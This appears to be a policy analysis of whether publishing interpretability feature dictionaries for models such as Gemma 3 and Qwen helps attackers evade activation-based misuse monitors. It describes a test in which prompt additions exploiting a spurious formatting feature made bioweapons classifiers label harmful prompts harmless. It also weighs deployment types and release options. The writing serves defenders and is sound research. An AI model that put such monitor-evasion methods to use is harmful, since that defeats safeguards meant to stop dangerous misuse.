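In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, after a project that involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. They hope researchers will use the dictionaries to work on jailbreaks, among other problems. Their announcement shows a feature that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. Their demo on Neuronpedia shows safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model and links to the dictionaries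 for download.

Alibaba's Qwen Team followed in April 2026 with *Qwen-Scope*, 14 groups of dictionaries for seven models. Each group has one dictionary per layer, for 544 in all. Six of the seven are base models, not trained for conversation, so a company that monitors a chat model might need to train these dictionaries further. On Neuronpedia, visitors can browse the *Qwen-Scope* features and search their descriptions, but can't search by running their own text through the model.

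Two smaller releases deal directly with hazardous biology. In May 2026, DeLeeuw published three biology dictionaries, two for a Gemma 2 model and one for a Gemma 4 model. The two Gemma 2 dictionaries were produced on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. Yu and Olson released dictionaries for three depths of the protein-design model RFdiffusion3 and two depths of RoseTTAFold3, along with a catalogue of features associated with hazardous proteins.

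OpenAI and Anthropic have released less about their own models. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) came with code and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an old public model. OpenAI also trained a dictionary with 16 million features for GPT-4, but released only a viewer that shows example texts for them. Templeton and colleagues likewise published examples of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, including features for dangerous content. They left out details such as the model's size, explaining that the model is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons.

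Anthropic took a similar approach with a newer tool. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes language models trained to put activations into words. Anthropic used them to study Claude, but the trained versions it released are for several open models. Neither company appears to have released a dictionary for any of its closed commercial models. The public dictionaries described here are for models that people can already download, which limits how much extra help they give an attacker.

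### Defining the effect of publication

A high evasion rate against a monitor with a public dictionary would not show that publication did any harm, because the attackers might have succeeded anyway. The relevant quantity is the difference publication makes at equal effort. If n is the number of attempts, it is

G(n) = P(evasion within n attempts, with publication) − P(evasion within n attempts, without publication)

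Suppose publication doubles an attacker's chance of success on each independent attempt, from 1% to 2%.

| Attempts | Without publication | With publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 points |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 points |

A determined attacker with unlimited attempts gets past the classifier whether or not the features are published. Publication matters more if the operator closes accounts after a few flags, because the attacker then has to succeed quickly. It could also let an attacker develop most of the attack in private and make fewer attempts on the live service.

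A developer could measure G by giving two groups of red-teamers the same monitor and number of attempts, but giving only one group the dictionary. The developer would need about 50 red-teamers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 100-attempt difference in this example. Automated attackers would make the experiment cheaper. No published study appears to have run this experiment with a misuse monitor.

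### Anthropic's altered-prompt test

A test by Bricken and colleagues on their bioweapons classifiers comes closest to measuring whether publishing the features helps attackers. Reading the features had shown them that the classifiers treated an irrelevant formatting pattern as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three short additions based on this fault and attached each one to 300 harmful prompts from the training data, giving 900 altered prompts. Both the feature classifier and the linear probe on raw activations had given the original prompts high probabilities of being harmful, but they classified almost all of the altered prompts as harmless.

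For comparison, the team used the raw activations instead to look for a weakness, and wrote three additions based on what it found. These were much less effective, and both classifiers still labelled the vast majority of the altered prompts as harmful.

This is the strongest evidence for concern about publication, because features led the team to a far more serious fault than raw activations did. Keeping the features secret would not have protected the linear probe. The fault came from training data that both classifiers shared, so the weakness found through the features also worked on the probe, which didn't use them.

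The test is still far from measuring G. It used 900 prompts but compared only two weaknesses, one found by each method, and a second search of the raw activations might have found a better one. The researchers also had the classifiers' weights and training data, which an outsider with only a public dictionary would lack. That outsider might see that a formatting feature exists without knowing that the classifier had learned to treat it as evidence that a request is harmless.

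The team altered prompts from the classifiers' training data and reported only the classifiers' scores. They did not report whether the language model answered the altered prompts or whether another safeguard would have stopped them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the general concern that if everyone knows which features a monitor depends on, attackers may be able to write requests that do not activate them. Their survey of research on the inner workings of models classes adversarial risk as one that already exists, but its example is of attackers using published methods to insert false information into a model. The survey gives no measurement of how much public features help anyone evade a monitor.

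### Why publication may add little

Anyone who has a model's weights can train a dictionary for it. Alibaba Cloud says it trained the Qwen dictionaries on half a billion tokens. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on that much text and training one dictionary on the results would take roughly 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or less than a day on one data-centre graphics processor. DeLeeuw's dictionary for the small Gemma 4 model took even less computation.

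A good dictionary can take much more work to make. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o dictionary on more than 250 times as much text as Alibaba used. Publishing a well-made dictionary for a large model could therefore save an attacker significant work, even if the attacker could have made the same dictionary.

A public dictionary may also differ from the one a monitor uses. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failings of sparse autoencoders. An operator who trains a private dictionary on the same layer may get different features, so knowing the public ones exactly would help an attacker less. This protection is limited because some weaknesses don't depend on the dictionary. For example, the fault in Anthropic's classifiers also affected a probe that had no dictionary.

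Defenders can use public features too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin used public dictionaries to find features whose weight depended on a single training dataset. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on what happens after publication. Let E(M, K) be the chance of evasion when attackers with knowledge K face monitor M. If publication changes their knowledge from K₀ to K₁ and leads the operator to improve the monitor from M₀ to M₁, the total effect is

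E(M₁, K₁) − E(M₀, K₀) = [E(M₀, K₁) − E(M₀, K₀)] + [E(M₁, K₁) − E(M₀, K₁)]

The first bracket is G, the attackers' gain against an unchanged monitor. The second is the effect of the repairs, which should be negative. In the earlier example, publication raised the chance of evasion within 100 attempts from 63% to 87%. If the operator then repaired the monitor so that each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, this chance would fall to 39%, leaving attackers worse off than before publication.

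This argument works only if the repairs require publication. Anthropic and OpenAI can train dictionaries and look for faults in their own monitors without publishing anything. Publication mainly helps universities and smaller companies that could not otherwise afford a dictionary, and large companies if outsiders report faults their own staff missed.

Repairs may also fail. When Fomin removed the features that depended on particular datasets, the classifiers barely improved. Publishing the features would do the most harm if they showed attackers a weakness that operators don't know how to fix.

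### Four kinds of deployment

Customers of a closed model such as Claude cannot access its activations, so they could not compute features for their own prompts even if the company published the dictionary. Labels and example texts might still give attackers ideas for evading the classifier, but they would have to test each idea on the live service, where failures can lead to a ban. Publishing a closed model's features should therefore help attackers only a little, unless the company also publishes the classifier's weights or training data.

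A company can also host an open model, such as Gemma 3, and monitor it with public features. Attackers can then download the model and the dictionary and privately check which features a prompt activates. They still have to guess which features the monitor uses and how it weighs them. Publication could make evasion noticeably easier, but the extra harm may be small, because these attackers could run the model without the monitor. The monitor matters mainly against attackers who lack the hardware to run the model, and on services that add something the public model lacks, such as private data or access to tools.

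People who run an open model privately can leave the monitor out. Evasion then succeeds every time, whether or not the dictionary is public, so G is zero. Withholding the dictionary therefore doesn't reduce this kind of misuse, and a developer worried about it has to decide whether to release the model.

The fourth arrangement uses a small public model to screen messages for a closed one, as Rakuten's personal-data detector does with Llama 3.1 8B. *When Benchmarks Lie* recommends this "sidecar" to developers who can't read the main model's activations. Attackers have a reason to evade it because they can't get the closed model's help anywhere else. They can also study the sidecar indefinitely without being noticed. G could therefore be larger here than for a closed model that monitors its own activations.

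Even if publishing the features helps attackers, much of the exposure comes from using a public model. Attackers who have its weights can train their own feature dictionary or use methods that need no features. A stronger closed model may also understand disguised requests that a small sidecar model that screens requests does not, whether or not anyone has published a dictionary.

The operator can make the sidecar harder to copy by fine-tuning it privately, though a public dictionary may still work fairly well on the altered model. Fomin suggests instead that a developer build a monitor from activations and train a text classifier to imitate it. The operator would then deploy only the text classifier, whose weights can stay private.

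### Keeping the design secret

A long-standing principle in computer security is that a defence should not depend on a secret design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

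Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help, because attackers who don't know how a system works have to find out before they can look for its flaws. A developer who has taken every other precaution may therefore gain something from secrecy. But Hall and colleagues object to using secrecy as the main protection, because it can create a false sense of security and it keeps out people who would have reported flaws. Attackers may also find flaws that nobody has published.

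Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to misuse monitors. A cipher can stay secure after its design is published because its security depends on a key, which users can replace if it leaks. The nearest equivalents in a feature classifier are its weights, threshold and training data. These work poorly as keys because a new classifier trained on the same examples would probably make most of the same mistakes, and attackers can learn about it by watching which requests the service blocks.

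Existing monitors would also fail a strict version of the test. In one of the studies described earlier, attackers who could check every attempt against a linear probe evaded it completely, and there is no reason to expect a feature classifier to do much better. Operators therefore have good reason to keep their weights and thresholds secret for now, as long as they don't rely on them staying secret.

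Barez and colleagues advise developers to test a system before deployment against adversaries who fully understand its safeguards, and to combine several kinds of safeguard. Comparing these adversaries with red-teamers who have ordinary access also shows how much a monitor depends on secrecy. If red-teamers with ordinary access evade it 5% of the time and those with the dictionary, weights and training data evade it 80% of the time, most of its protection depends on keeping those parts secret. If the two rates are close, publishing those parts adds little risk.

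Openness doesn't automatically improve security either. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source helps only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Likewise, a public dictionary helps defenders only if someone examines it for faults. Once a company notices a report of a fault, it can refit a logistic regression in minutes, but collecting the examples needed to correct the fault takes longer.

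### Choosing what to release

A full release, as with Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope*, does the most for research because others can repeat the experiments and people who build monitors for these models don't have to train their own dictionaries. The added risk should be modest because the models are already public. Yu and Olson went further by publishing a catalogue of features associated with hazardous proteins. Such a catalogue saves defenders the work of finding those features, but it would also save that work for anyone trying to avoid them.

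A more cautious developer could release a general dictionary and withhold the parts that concern hazards. Goodfire did something like this when it removed many harmful features from a public dictionary. But a bioweapons monitor needs those features, so withholding them hurts small defenders badly. People who have the model's weights can also train a replacement. Withholding makes most sense when a hazard dictionary works well and is expensive to reproduce, and DeLeeuw's dictionaries meet neither condition.

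DeLeeuw published the biology dictionaries but requires a signed declaration for access to the most hazardous test prompts. A restrictive licence forbids uses that violate human rights, including any use in weapons systems. DeLeeuw chose it because ordinary open-source licences would allow someone to use the project's scores as feedback for writing prompts that get past a model's refusals. The *Qwen-Scope* terms of use also withdraw permission from people who break them. Such terms may influence companies and universities, which have something to lose in court, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

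Another option is to release code without trained classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* comes with its training and evaluation code, but not the trained probes or model activations. Fomin argues that the code mainly helps people audit their own classifiers, since the datasets were already public. Fomin also argues that attackers gain little from learning that classifiers do badly on unfamiliar datasets, because attackers already evade detection in practice and can find blind spots more easily by trial and error.

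Withholding the probes protects very little. The models and datasets are public, and the fitting procedure gives the same result each time, so someone with the code could rebuild nearly the same probes. Withholding would better protect a commercial monitor whose training data was private. Even if the company published its code and dictionary, outsiders would still have to guess what the classifier had learned.

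A viewer like the one for GPT-4 reveals less than a dictionary does, because it shows readers what features respond to but doesn't let them compute the features for new text. Outsiders can use it to check some claims about the features, but not to build or test a monitor.

Researchers face the same choices when they find a specific fault. Security researchers usually tell the developer privately first and publish after a delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Barez and colleagues recommend this for detailed findings about deployed models, and say researchers should sometimes not publish them at all. DeLeeuw would follow this approach if the project found a feature that someone could suppress to disable a model's refusals.

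A developer needs to look for such faults before releasing a dictionary, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. The developer could give the dictionary to one of two groups of red-teamers, and publish it if both groups do about equally well against the monitors that depend on it.
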